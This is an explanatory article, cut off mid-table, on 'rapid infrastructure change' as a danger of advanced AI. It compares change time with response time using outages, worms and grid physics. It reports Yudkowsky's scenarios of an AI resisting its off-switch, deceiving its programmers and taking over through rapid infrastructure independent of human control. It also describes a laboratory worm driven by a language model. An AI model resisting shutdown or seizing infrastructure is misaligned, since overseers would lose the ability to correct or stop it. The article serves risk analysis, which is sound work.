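# Rapid infrastructure change as a danger of advanced AI: how fast physical and digital systems could be altered, and how fast people could respond

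## What rapid infrastructure change means, and why it was listed as a danger

Rapid infrastructure is the ability to build or alter large physical or digital systems faster than others can respond. Infrastructure means the shared systems that other activity depends on, such as power, water, networks, software platforms, transport, markets and factories. The phrase "rapid infrastructure" comes from the early literature on AI alignment. In *AI alignment*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) described the field's aim as creating intelligent computer systems "such that running them is a good idea".

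Rapid infrastructure change raises the question of how much of the world an AI system could change before anyone stopped it. Much of the literature on AI dangers addresses less straightforward questions, such as what goals a system might have or what it might hide. The question of how much could change before anyone intervened also applies to a government, a company or a faulty software update, so much of the evidence on it does not involve advanced AI.

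### Where the phrase comes from

The source is *Advanced agent properties*, an article on Arbital by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Arbital was a website that its makers intended as a successor to Wikipedia. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project ended in 2017, and the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public articles to the forum.

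*Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the site's writing on alignment to roughly 2015 to 2017. One revision of the article mentions AlphaGo's Go moves that puzzled human champions, so it must have been written after DeepMind made the program public in January 2016. Yudkowsky (2017) used the article's vocabulary to define a companion term in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* in January 2017. So 2016 is a fair date for the idea, several years before language models could run commands on anyone's computer.

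An "advanced agent property", in Yudkowsky's usage, is an ability that makes a particular safety problem start to matter. In his standard example, an AI system has no reason to stop people from pressing its off-switch until it can represent that the switch exists and that pressing it would interfere with the system's goals. Yudkowsky holds that people may need to have solved a problem *by the time* an AI system first acquires the matching ability, so he did not intend these thresholds as signals to begin work. This is especially relevant to rapid infrastructure, which is defined by a shortage of time.

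The phrase appears near the end of the article, in an outline that Yudkowsky marked as work in progress. Under "dangerous domains" he listed "human modeling", along with social manipulation, the realisation that deceiving one's programmers might be useful, and the anticipation of people's strategic responses. He listed "rapid infrastructure" next but didn't define it, so readers have to infer what he meant from the rest of the article. In the archived copy, the outline still ends with a note to write out the dangerous uses and link each to the cognitive abilities behind it.

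The most useful passage is on "pivotal material capabilities", which are abilities to make physical things that could decide who holds power. It begins with an AI system that can predict how proteins fold, design new ones, and progress from there to molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). Yudkowsky held that such a system would have potentially pivotal abilities even if it did badly at everything else. In an unsigned comment under the article, one reader drew the natural conclusion that an "advanced" agent need not be very smart, as long as it can affect the world a lot.

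Yudkowsky then allowed that other technologies might be pivotal too. Ordinary self-replicating manufacturing, in which factories and robots make more factories and robots, could qualify "given enough lead time". Nanotechnology would need less lead time because small mechanisms move quickly and a machine that builds from atoms has a practically endless supply of perfect, identical parts. He concluded that any skill would qualify if it led to "rapid infrastructure or other ways of quickly gaining a decisive real-world technological advantage".

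The outline has a separate entry for "speed surpassing human reaction times in some interesting domain", followed by four adverbs that Yudkowsky also left unexplained: "socially, organizationally, individually, materially". He most likely meant that people have several reaction times, which differ enormously. A driver brakes in a second or two, while a hospital may take months to approve a new procedure and a parliament may take years to pass a law. Materials add their own delay, because a repair crew that knows what to do still has to wait for the spare part. An AI system could easily be faster than people in one of these ways and not in another. Trading software, for example, has long been faster than individual stockbrokers, but that doesn't imply it could build a power station overnight.

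### Why speed would be dangerous

A newly trained AI system starts with almost no material resources. It runs on computers that belong to somebody else, while the people who might want to stop it have the factories, power stations and police. Yudkowsky argued on Arbital that a strongly superhuman system could win despite this disadvantage, much as a superhuman Go player could give the best human player a handicap and still win. His examples include a system taking over the stock market within a month, starting from $1,000, and one defeating the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start.

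He offered no calculation for either, and they are best read as illustrating that superior resources help only if someone notices the conflict and the resources arrive in time to be used.

In a later essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky went further and claimed that a sufficiently capable system would have little difficulty reaching overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". Most ordinary ways to stop a machine, such as cutting its electricity, disconnecting it, or refusing to sell it parts, work because the machine depends on something that people control. None of these would stop a system with its own power supply and workshops. In the pessimistic version, rapid infrastructure change would therefore both give the system the material means it lacked and remove people's usual ways of stopping it.

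The argument assumes that greater intelligence brings greater engineering skill, and that greater engineering skill brings faster building. The article gives little support for the second step. Yudkowsky gave two physical reasons why nanotechnology should be fast, but no estimate for ordinary factories beyond the remark about lead time. A factory that takes three years to build because concrete must cure and transformers are on back order may not go up much faster with a cleverer designer.

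In another unsigned comment under the article, the writer complained more broadly that Yudkowsky moved between two pictures, one of extremely powerful AI and one of systems that beat people at some tasks and lose at others. The commenter also doubted most of his specific views about which tasks would turn out to be easy, and wanted control methods that work across a wide range of ability. That seems right, and it matters here because a system that could never design a nanomachine might still be able to change a setting on a million computers. Whether that is dangerous depends on facts about computers and the people who maintain them, which we can learn without settling any questions about superintelligence.

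### Bostrom's infrastructure profusion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a confusingly similar term, "infrastructure profusion", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It refers to an agent turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, which prevents whatever humanity might have done with them. In one of his examples, an AI system whose only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, converts the solar system, including its people, into computing hardware. Giving the system a modest goal may not prevent this. A system whose task is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be wholly certain that it counted them correctly, so it always has some use for more equipment to check.

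Profusion concerns what an AI system would build and why. The definition doesn't depend on speed, so a profusion that took ten thousand years would still count. Bostrom also discussed it as a failure that comes after an AI system has gained what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Rapid infrastructure change comes earlier, as one way a system might gain that lead.

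Rapid infrastructure change also doesn't require a grand goal, such as filling the universe with something. Someone who sends a broken update to every computer in a hospital chain may change a great deal of infrastructure faster than anyone can respond.

### Altering what exists and building what does not

There are two routes to a large, fast change, and they have little in common physically.

An actor can alter systems that already exist. Because the equipment is already built and connected, the actor only has to send instructions, and the change can spread about as fast as the instructions do. The actor still needs access, either by being let in or because nobody keeps them out, and can alter only as many pumps or other machines as already exist.

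An actor can instead build new systems, which takes materials, energy, machines, space and permission. The amount of existing infrastructure doesn't limit how much can eventually be built, but construction starts small and slow. The result becomes large only if construction continues for a long time or the new machines help build more machines.

Yudkowsky's article covers both building new infrastructure and taking over existing infrastructure. The passage on self-copying factories and nanotechnology is about building. In a passage on rapid gains in capability, he considered an AI system that understands Internet security well enough to obtain much more computing power for itself, presumably by taking over other people's computers. The two can also combine, as when someone reprograms a working factory to make something else.

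When a scenario has an AI altering existing systems, sceptics should ask how it got access and whether the machines are similar enough for one method to work on all of them. They should ask where the materials, such as steel, came from if the scenario has it building new ones.

### The terms, with everyday examples

Suppose a washing machine hose bursts while the owner is upstairs. *Change time* runs from the first event until the change is large enough to matter. Here, that might be the ten minutes the water takes to reach the living-room carpet. *Response time* is how long people need to notice a change, understand it, decide what to do and act. The owner has to hear the water, work out where it is coming from, decide whether to fetch a bucket or close the stopcock, and then do it. *Recovery time* here runs from when the water stops until the floorboards are dry, perhaps a month later.

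Response time starts when the pipe bursts, so it includes the minutes before anyone notices. Slow changes can therefore be dangerous too. A pinhole leak behind a wall releases very little water per hour, but the owner may take two years to find it, and by then the beams are rotten. Recovery time also matters, because two changes of the same size can do very different amounts of harm if people can reverse one in an hour by restoring the old settings but have to order a new turbine to reverse the other.

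*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Savings at 7% interest double in about ten years. Bacteria in food left out in a warm kitchen can double in about twenty minutes.

A *central management system*, which engineers call a control plane, is software that can configure or update many machines with one instruction. A school's IT office uses one when it installs exam software on every pupil's laptop overnight. *Operational technology* means computers that monitor and run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, breakers and turbines. Their failures can have physical effects, as when a lift controller fails and leaves people stuck between floors.

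*Tight coupling* is a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect one another so quickly that there is no time to intervene. Processes cannot be delayed, steps have to follow a fixed order, and the only spare capacity is what the designers built in. Cars travelling nose to tail on a motorway are tightly coupled. If one driver brakes, the fifth car back may hit the fourth before its driver knows anything is wrong. With longer gaps, the same braking delays everyone by a few seconds. Perrow's example of loose coupling was the university, where a professor's illness postpones a class but has little other effect.

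Perrow combined tight coupling with interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. He argued that a system with both will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful its staff are. Tight coupling shortens the change time, and complexity lengthens the response time because people need longer to understand what is happening. Not everyone accepted his pessimism. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that had run such systems for long periods with very few disasters, which suggests that training and redundancy can recover some of the lost time.

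### Change time against response time

With these terms the comparison becomes simple arithmetic. Let T be the response time. If a change proceeds at a steady rate r, then the amount of change before people act is

r × T.

A technician who reconfigures 20 machines an hour by hand will have changed 480 of them after 24 hours. If the change instead feeds on itself, with doubling time d, the starting amount grows to

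starting amount × 2^(T/d).

If people again take T = 24 hours to respond, a doubling time of one hour allows 24 doublings, enough to turn a single altered machine into about 17 million (2^24). With a doubling time of one year, the same 24 hours is 1/365 of a doubling, and the growth is only about 0.2%, which people would need careful instruments to detect.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 24-hour response | Time to grow a millionfold |
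|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 17 million times | about 20 hours |
| 1 day | 2 times | about 20 days |
| 1 week | about 10% | about 20 weeks |
| 1 year | about 0.2% | about 20 years |

The last column gives the change time, which is how long the process takes to reach a scale that matters. If that scale is a million machines and the process starts from one, it takes about twenty doublings, so the change time is about 20 × d, where d is the doubling time. A change counts as rapid here when its change time is less than T.

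The formula depends only on the ratio T/d, which explains what Yudkowsky meant by "enough lead time". Factories that double every year with a twenty-year head start multiply as much as machines that double every hour with a twenty-hour head start. A slowly growing system can still get far enough ahead if people don't notice it, or don't mind it, for long enough. In practice, hiding a process on other people's computers for twenty hours is much easier than hiding a growing industry for twenty years.

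The formula also shows roughly how extreme the stock-market illustration is. If the world's listed shares are worth very roughly $100 trillion, turning $1,000 into that much in a month takes about 37 doublings, or one about every 20 hours, while even doubling their money every year would make an investor famous.

Responding faster reduces damage far more when the damage doubles every hour than when it grows at a steady rate. At a steady rate, cutting the response time T from 24 hours to 12 halves the damage. With hourly doubling, the same cut reduces the multiplier from about 17 million to 4,096, and an extra hour of confusion doubles the damage.

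Neither formula holds indefinitely. A process that spreads from machine to machine slows as it runs out of reachable machines, and factories run short of ore, power or customers. Doubling times measured early on are therefore a poor guide to the later stages. Central management systems can make changes faster than either formula predicts, because they don't rely on doubling. If one instruction reaches a million machines within an hour, the change is complete 23 hours before a 24-hour response arrives, and shortening that response to 12 hours would save none of them. Only a faster recovery, or an obstacle put in place before anyone sends the instruction, would help.

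So the conclusion depends on the values of r, d and T, which range from seconds to decades. Arbital's article gives no values for any actual system, so it doesn't establish which real systems are near the scale of hours and which are near the scale of years.

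## How one change spreads through software and networks

A small change to software or a network becomes a large one when somebody sends one instruction to many machines, when a part that many other services need fails, or when code copies itself from machine to machine. All three have happened on a large scale, and operators or researchers later published the timelines. AI caused none of the outages described here. The only case in which an AI system did the spreading was a 2026 laboratory experiment.

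### One instruction to millions of machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on servers, office computers and airport check-in computers to detect intruders. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one of these files to customers' Windows machines, and the machines that loaded it crashed.

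CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to the July file, which used 21 inputs when the part of Falcon that reads such files received only 20. The mismatch had done no harm for months because earlier files accepted any value for the twenty-first input. The July file required Falcon to compare that input with a specific value, so Falcon read past the end of its list into unrelated memory. Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was written as if 21 inputs would be supplied.

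The company withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, which is quick for a problem that someone first had to notice and trace. The next day David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president, estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the world's total and an average of about 109,000 a minute. Customers had little chance to intervene, because the setting that let them run an older version of Falcon itself didn't apply to these files. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release, sending a file to a small group of machines first.

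Repair was much slower. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so most affected machines crashed at every restart before they could download the corrected file from the central system that had sent the faulty one. Somebody usually had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type in a 48-digit recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or roughly a year's work for 1,000 people.

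CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July, almost 11 days after the release, and that the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

A mistaken instruction is much easier to reverse if the machines can still receive new ones. Gupta reported in *Microsoft Azure, 365 Services hit by significant global outage* that Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in October 2025 after what the company suspected was "an inadvertent configuration change". Engineers blocked further changes and restored the last working settings, without anyone having to visit millions of computers. Microsoft reported a strong recovery within about five hours of the first complaints.

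### One missing address at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Its failure of 19–20 October 2025 began with a blank entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to translate names into numerical addresses. AWS uses automatic software to keep the addresses of its database service, DynamoDB, up to date. One program draws up plans, and three copies of another program apply them independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

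According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), one copy of the software that manages DynamoDB's addresses ran unusually slowly and applied an old plan over a newer one. It had checked that its plan was current, but the check was out of date by the time it acted. Meanwhile, a second copy had finished applying the newer plan and began deleting old ones, including the one the first copy had just applied. The deletion removed all the addresses for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region and left the software in a state that none of the copies could repair.

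DynamoDB's addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after they disappeared. The incident was not close to over, because other services were also affected.

But AWS's service for renting out virtual machines tracked its physical servers in DynamoDB. Each server held a lease that the management software had to renew regularly, and many leases lapsed while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the software, but other delays followed, and the last of the main services recovered at 2:09 p.m., nearly 12 hours after the addresses came back.

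Snapchat, Signal and many other services went down for at least part of that time, although no one had sent them a faulty update. The size of the disruption depended on how many services needed the missing entry, directly or through another service, and a customer could hardly have worked that out in advance. AWS afterwards switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

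### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, work at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures across the country. The contractor L3Harris, which runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre and installing a new router, a device that passes data between parts of a network.

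FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December. A technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. He returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre line was preventing the router from configuring itself. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, Bedford testified that the technician "ultimately forced it through", setting off a flood of signals that began on a backup copper line and spread across the network.

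The flood was small by modern standards. MeriTalk reported that the FAA counted 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday* noted that a modern network could typically handle hundreds of thousands. The FAA's older equipment could not handle the load, and communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Staff in Indianapolis, several hundred miles from El Dorado, were the first to have trouble reaching flight crews.

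Backup lines didn't solve the problem, because controllers reported intermittent signals on both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). L3Harris had also replaced a router in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier. That router caused no trouble until the El Dorado router, in a neighboring state, came on and somehow triggered it to flood the network too.

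The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. International Business Times UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* reports that the order to stop departures began at 3:54 and ended at 8:15, 4 hours and 21 minutes later. Reports of nearly five hours appear to count from 3:30. If 3:54 is right, the FAA took only about 24 minutes to stop the country's departures. It could act that quickly because grounding aircraft is a sensible precaution even when nobody knows what has gone wrong.

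About 3,500 aircraft were already flying, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Some radio and radar still worked, and all the aircraft landed safely. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking the two sites, and technicians turned off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution.

The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change from copper to fibre made worse. The chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the new device's maker, Juniper Networks, said that the equipment ran as L3Harris had configured it, with a broadcasting feature switched on that the job didn't require, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy sided with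 the manufacturer in testimony on 2 December, calling the failure "our vendor's error". According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, he also acknowledged that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and he asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

The two companies' accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because a device can follow its settings exactly and still be incompatible with the older equipment next to it. The companies now disagree mainly about who should have foreseen the incompatibility, and both have a lot of money at stake.

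Testing had given little warning. The FAA had tested the router for a year, and 68 earlier installations had gone well, according to Engadget's *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*. But if every installation has the same independent chance of failure, 68 successes in a row are compatible with a chance of about 4%. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. Even one failure per 1,000 installations would cause three or four floods on average before it finished, unless it also changed the network so that one bad router couldn't disturb the rest.

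Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, and none of the published explanations involves AI. Disruption continued for about three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

### When rerouting makes a failure worse

Microsoft had a large outage on 12–13 November 2026. Konkel (2026) reported in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that officials saw no connection between the outage and the ground stop. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI. The outage shows more clearly than the other failures how a mechanism for keeping services running can spread a fault.

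Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The underlying defect came from a July update to the gateway servers, which pass users' requests to Microsoft's services. Microsoft had rolled the update out over several weeks and saw no problem for more than three months. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft had tested the update mainly on less powerful servers, but the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

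About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meetings program, had moved from one gateway system to the one that also served email. Nearly 14% of that system's server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Microsoft said the reduced capacity would have been harmless by itself. Combined with the extra traffic, it triggered the July defect, and servers began to stop responding.

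Microsoft's software then did what it normally does when a server fails, and sent the traffic to healthy ones. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reported that this made matters worse. If f is the share of servers out of action, and the rest divide the same total traffic evenly, each survivor carries

1 / (1 − f)

times its normal load. With 14% of servers gone, the survivors carry about 16% more than usual. With half gone they carry twice as much, and with 80% gone five times as much. Every failure therefore makes the next one more likely. At the worst point, more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers had stopped responding. A separate mechanism should have kept the trouble within one group of servers, but it failed too.

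Reverting to an earlier version of the software wasn't enough, because the defect had been there for months. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that engineers had to identify the defect, restart the affected servers, apply a fix and restart them again. During the outage, some British hospitals postponed operations and went back to paper records. Microsoft had released the software gradually in July and nothing went wrong while it was watching. Gradual release offers much less protection against a fault that appears only under conditions that arise months later.

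### Code that copies itself

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, which appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, is still the standard example of a fast-spreading worm. It was only 376 bytes long and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply, so it could try thousands a second.

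David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all.

Simple doubling cannot describe the whole outbreak, because a worm runs out of new machines. The usual description is the logistic growth equation:

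dI/dt = kI(1 − I/N).

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number the worm can infect, and dI/dt is the number of new infections per second. The constant k is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per second at the start. The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. Without it, the number of infected machines would double at regular intervals. When half of the vulnerable machines are infected, half of the worm's successful hits land on machines that already have it, so the infection grows half as fast as it would without the bracket.

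A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives k = ln 2 / 8.5, or about 0.08 per second. The worm's scanning rate gives a similar value. The internet then had about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, roughly one random attempt in 57,000 would succeed. Moore and colleagues measured an early average of about 4,000 attempts per second from each infected machine. This gives k of about 0.07 per second and a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the observed 8.5 seconds.

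Starting from one infected machine, the solution to the equation is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−kt)).

| Time since the first infection | Plain doubling | Logistic equation | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 133 | 133 | 0.2% |
| 90 seconds | about 1,540 | about 1,510 | 2% |
| 120 seconds | about 17,800 | about 14,400 | 19% |
| 150 seconds | about 205,000 | about 54,900 | 73% |
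| 180 seconds | about 2.4 million | about 72,700 | 97% |

After one minute, an observer with a perfect count would have found only one vulnerable machine in 500 infected, and might have seen no reason to act. According to the equation, the outbreak would have been almost complete two minutes later. The real worm slowed down after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled many of the network links it needed. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone knocked out cash machines and disrupted airline flights.

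No team could have responded in three minutes, but many could have prevented the infection by installing a patch that Microsoft had released for the flaw six months earlier. Patching machines reduces N in the equation. It also reduces k, because random attempts then find fewer targets, and this slows the worm for everybody else. If half the owners had installed the patch, the worm would have infected half as many machines and taken about 17 seconds to double instead of 8.5.

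In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library from which programmers download pieces of JavaScript code called packages. Packages often depend on other packages, and installing one can automatically run a script that its author supplied. The worm used such scripts to search programmers' computers for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages that the key's owner maintained. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that more than 500 packages were compromised.

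A second version followed in November. The security company Wiz found stolen credentials in more than 25,000 repositories (online project folders), with about 1,000 new ones appearing every half hour for a time. That growth was steady rather than exponential. The repositories belonged to only about 350 users, so 25,000 repositories does not mean 25,000 infected computers.

The npm worms didn't use an AI model to choose or attack their targets, but AI may have helped someone write one of them. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written the September script, partly because of its comments and emojis.

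In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a laboratory worm that runs on an open-weight language model, meaning a model that anyone can download and run. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, built an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The worm ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have cut off its access.

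The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm spread to 20.4 of the 33 machines, about 62%, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded 44% of the time.

The Toronto worm spread far more slowly than Slammer. It grew from one machine to about 20 in a week, which takes between four and five doublings, so it doubled about every day and a half on average, though most of the spread may have come earlier in the week. The researchers had also built weaknesses into the network, and a well-maintained company should have fewer. But Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw, while the Toronto worm worked out a separate approach for each target. In the growth equation, it has a small k because it spreads slowly, but a large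 N because it can infect a much wider range of machines. At that pace, a company that notices an intrusion within hours would have time to respond, but one that takes a month would not.

### What made fast change possible

Several of these changes affected many machines because the machines ran the same software. CrowdStrike's file crashed millions of machines because they all read it the same way, and Slammer relied on a single database product. Companies have good reason to prefer uniformity because one team can maintain 10,000 identical computers far more cheaply than 10,000 different ones, and can repair them with one update. Running a mixture of systems offers some protection, but the Toronto experiment suggests it will offer less against attackers who can use AI to adapt to each machine.

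Wide privileges increased the harm each change could do. If Falcon had run outside the kernel, the bad file might have crashed only Falcon. An npm key that could publish just one package would have limited the worm to that package. Security software has often run in the kernel because it is hard to detect intruders there from outside. There is less reason to let an npm key publish every package its owner maintains, since this mostly saves programmers some trouble.

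In each case the software acted automatically, so no one had a chance to object. Falcon loaded new files on arrival, npm ran installation scripts, and AWS's software deleted a live plan without an engineer's approval. Requiring human approval at every step would also have drawbacks. CrowdStrike sends files quickly because attackers move quickly, and a customer who waited a week for each file would be exposed to new attacks during that week.

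Unmapped dependencies are probably the hardest of these weaknesses to remove. AWS could in principle have listed every service that needed DynamoDB. Microsoft could not have learned from a similar list that its gateway would fail if Teams traffic arrived while 14% of capacity was missing, because that dependence appeared only at a certain load. To find it, engineers would have had to test combinations of faults, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

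### Why recovery took longer

| Incident | Time until operators removed the cause | Further time until service was roughly normal |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | almost 11 days |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | nearly 12 hours |
| FAA, November 2026 | at most 4 hours 45 minutes | two to three days, for airline schedules |

Recovery from the CrowdStrike update took about 200 times as long as the faulty file was available. The delays in each incident had different causes. Technicians had to reach individual computers after the CrowdStrike update, AWS had to clear a backlog that its own systems had created, and airlines had aircraft and crews in the wrong cities after the ground stop. Faster engineers might have shortened AWS's recovery by a few hours, but Delta would still have had to move its crews to the right airports.

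A deliberate attacker, human or AI, would first have to obtain the kind of access that CrowdStrike's customers had given it willingly. With that access, the attacker could make recovery much harder by undoing repairs, which nobody was trying to do during the failures at CrowdStrike, AWS and the FAA. GitHub, which runs npm, removed the compromised packages in September 2025 and announced stricter rules for publishing. Before those rules had fully taken effect, the revised worm was spreading through npm, and some copies would try to delete the user's files if they found no credentials to steal.

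## How a power grid can fail in seconds

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations must supply, at every moment, what customers are using plus what the wires lose as heat. Batteries and reservoirs help, but only by acting as extra customers while they fill and as extra power stations while they empty. When an email service fails, by contrast, unsent messages can often wait on a server until engineers fix the fault.

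A grid is also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. A fault in one province can change conditions hundreds of kilometres away within seconds, and protective equipment reacts before anyone in a control room has read the alarm.

### Frequency, inertia and load shedding

Grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction in a regular cycle. The number of cycles per second is the frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Conventional power stations make this current by turning heavy rotors, all in step. If customers take more power than the turbines deliver, the extra energy comes from the rotors' motion, so every rotor on the grid slows down and the frequency falls. Frequency therefore shows whether supply is keeping up with demand.

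Inertia is the tendency of all that spinning metal to keep its speed. It doesn't replace lost power, but it gives other equipment a little time to do so. After a sudden loss of supply, frequency starts to fall at the rate

df/dt = f0·ΔP / (2·H·S).

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, and S is the total capacity of the spinning generators still connected. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy in the rotors alone could supply that full capacity. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so slowing it by 1% releases about 2% of its energy.

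Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 3 gigawatts (GW), the output of about three large nuclear reactors, and has S = 30 GW and H = 4 seconds. Frequency then falls at

50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 30) = 0.625 Hz per second,

and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. The rotors in this example hold 120 gigajoules, about as much energy as 550 electric-car batteries, on a grid that might serve 50 million people.

The formula gives only the starting rate of the frequency drop. Motors draw less power as they slow, and batteries can add power within about a second. Frequency also falls much more slowly in a larger grid, which is one reason countries connect their grids. With S = 300 GW, the same loss would take about 16 seconds to bring frequency down to 49 Hz.

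No operator could do anything useful in 1.6 seconds, so grids shed load automatically. A relay measures conditions on a line and opens a circuit breaker when a reading passes a set limit. As frequency falls, relays cut off blocks of customers in steps so that the rest can keep power, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe. If the first step in the example removed 1.5 GW of demand, frequency would fall half as fast, and removing another 1.5 GW would stop the fall.

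Relays at power stations protect the station itself. Running at the wrong speed can damage turbine blades, and high voltage can destroy insulation. Disconnecting the station saves an expensive machine but leaves the remaining stations with more demand to meet.

### What happened in Spain and Portugal

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current along a wire. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. They do this largely with reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing work for customers. Equipment raises the voltage nearby when it supplies reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, which tends to raise the voltage.

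At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. A small part of France also lost power briefly. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind caused by high voltage.

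The grid had oscillated twice in the previous half hour, with power, voltage and frequency swinging rhythmically. The first oscillation, at 0.63 cycles per second, began at 12:03, mainly in Spain and Portugal, and lasted about five minutes. The panel traced it to unstable power electronics in southern Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, distant parts of the continental grid swung against each other more slowly, about once every five seconds.

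Operators in Spain and France responded by reducing exports, switching on extra lines and holding the flow constant on a direct-current link between the countries. The swings died down, and the panel credited these measures. EPRI, an electricity research institute, gave them less credit because it estimated that damping was close to zero during the periods it examined. Whether or not the measures calmed the swings, they raised voltage by spreading less power over more lines.

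At 12:32 the voltage on Spain's main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, and the oscillations had stopped. The grid had collapsed 84 seconds later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units cut or stop 208 megawatts (MW) of output; net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
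| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and France disconnect |
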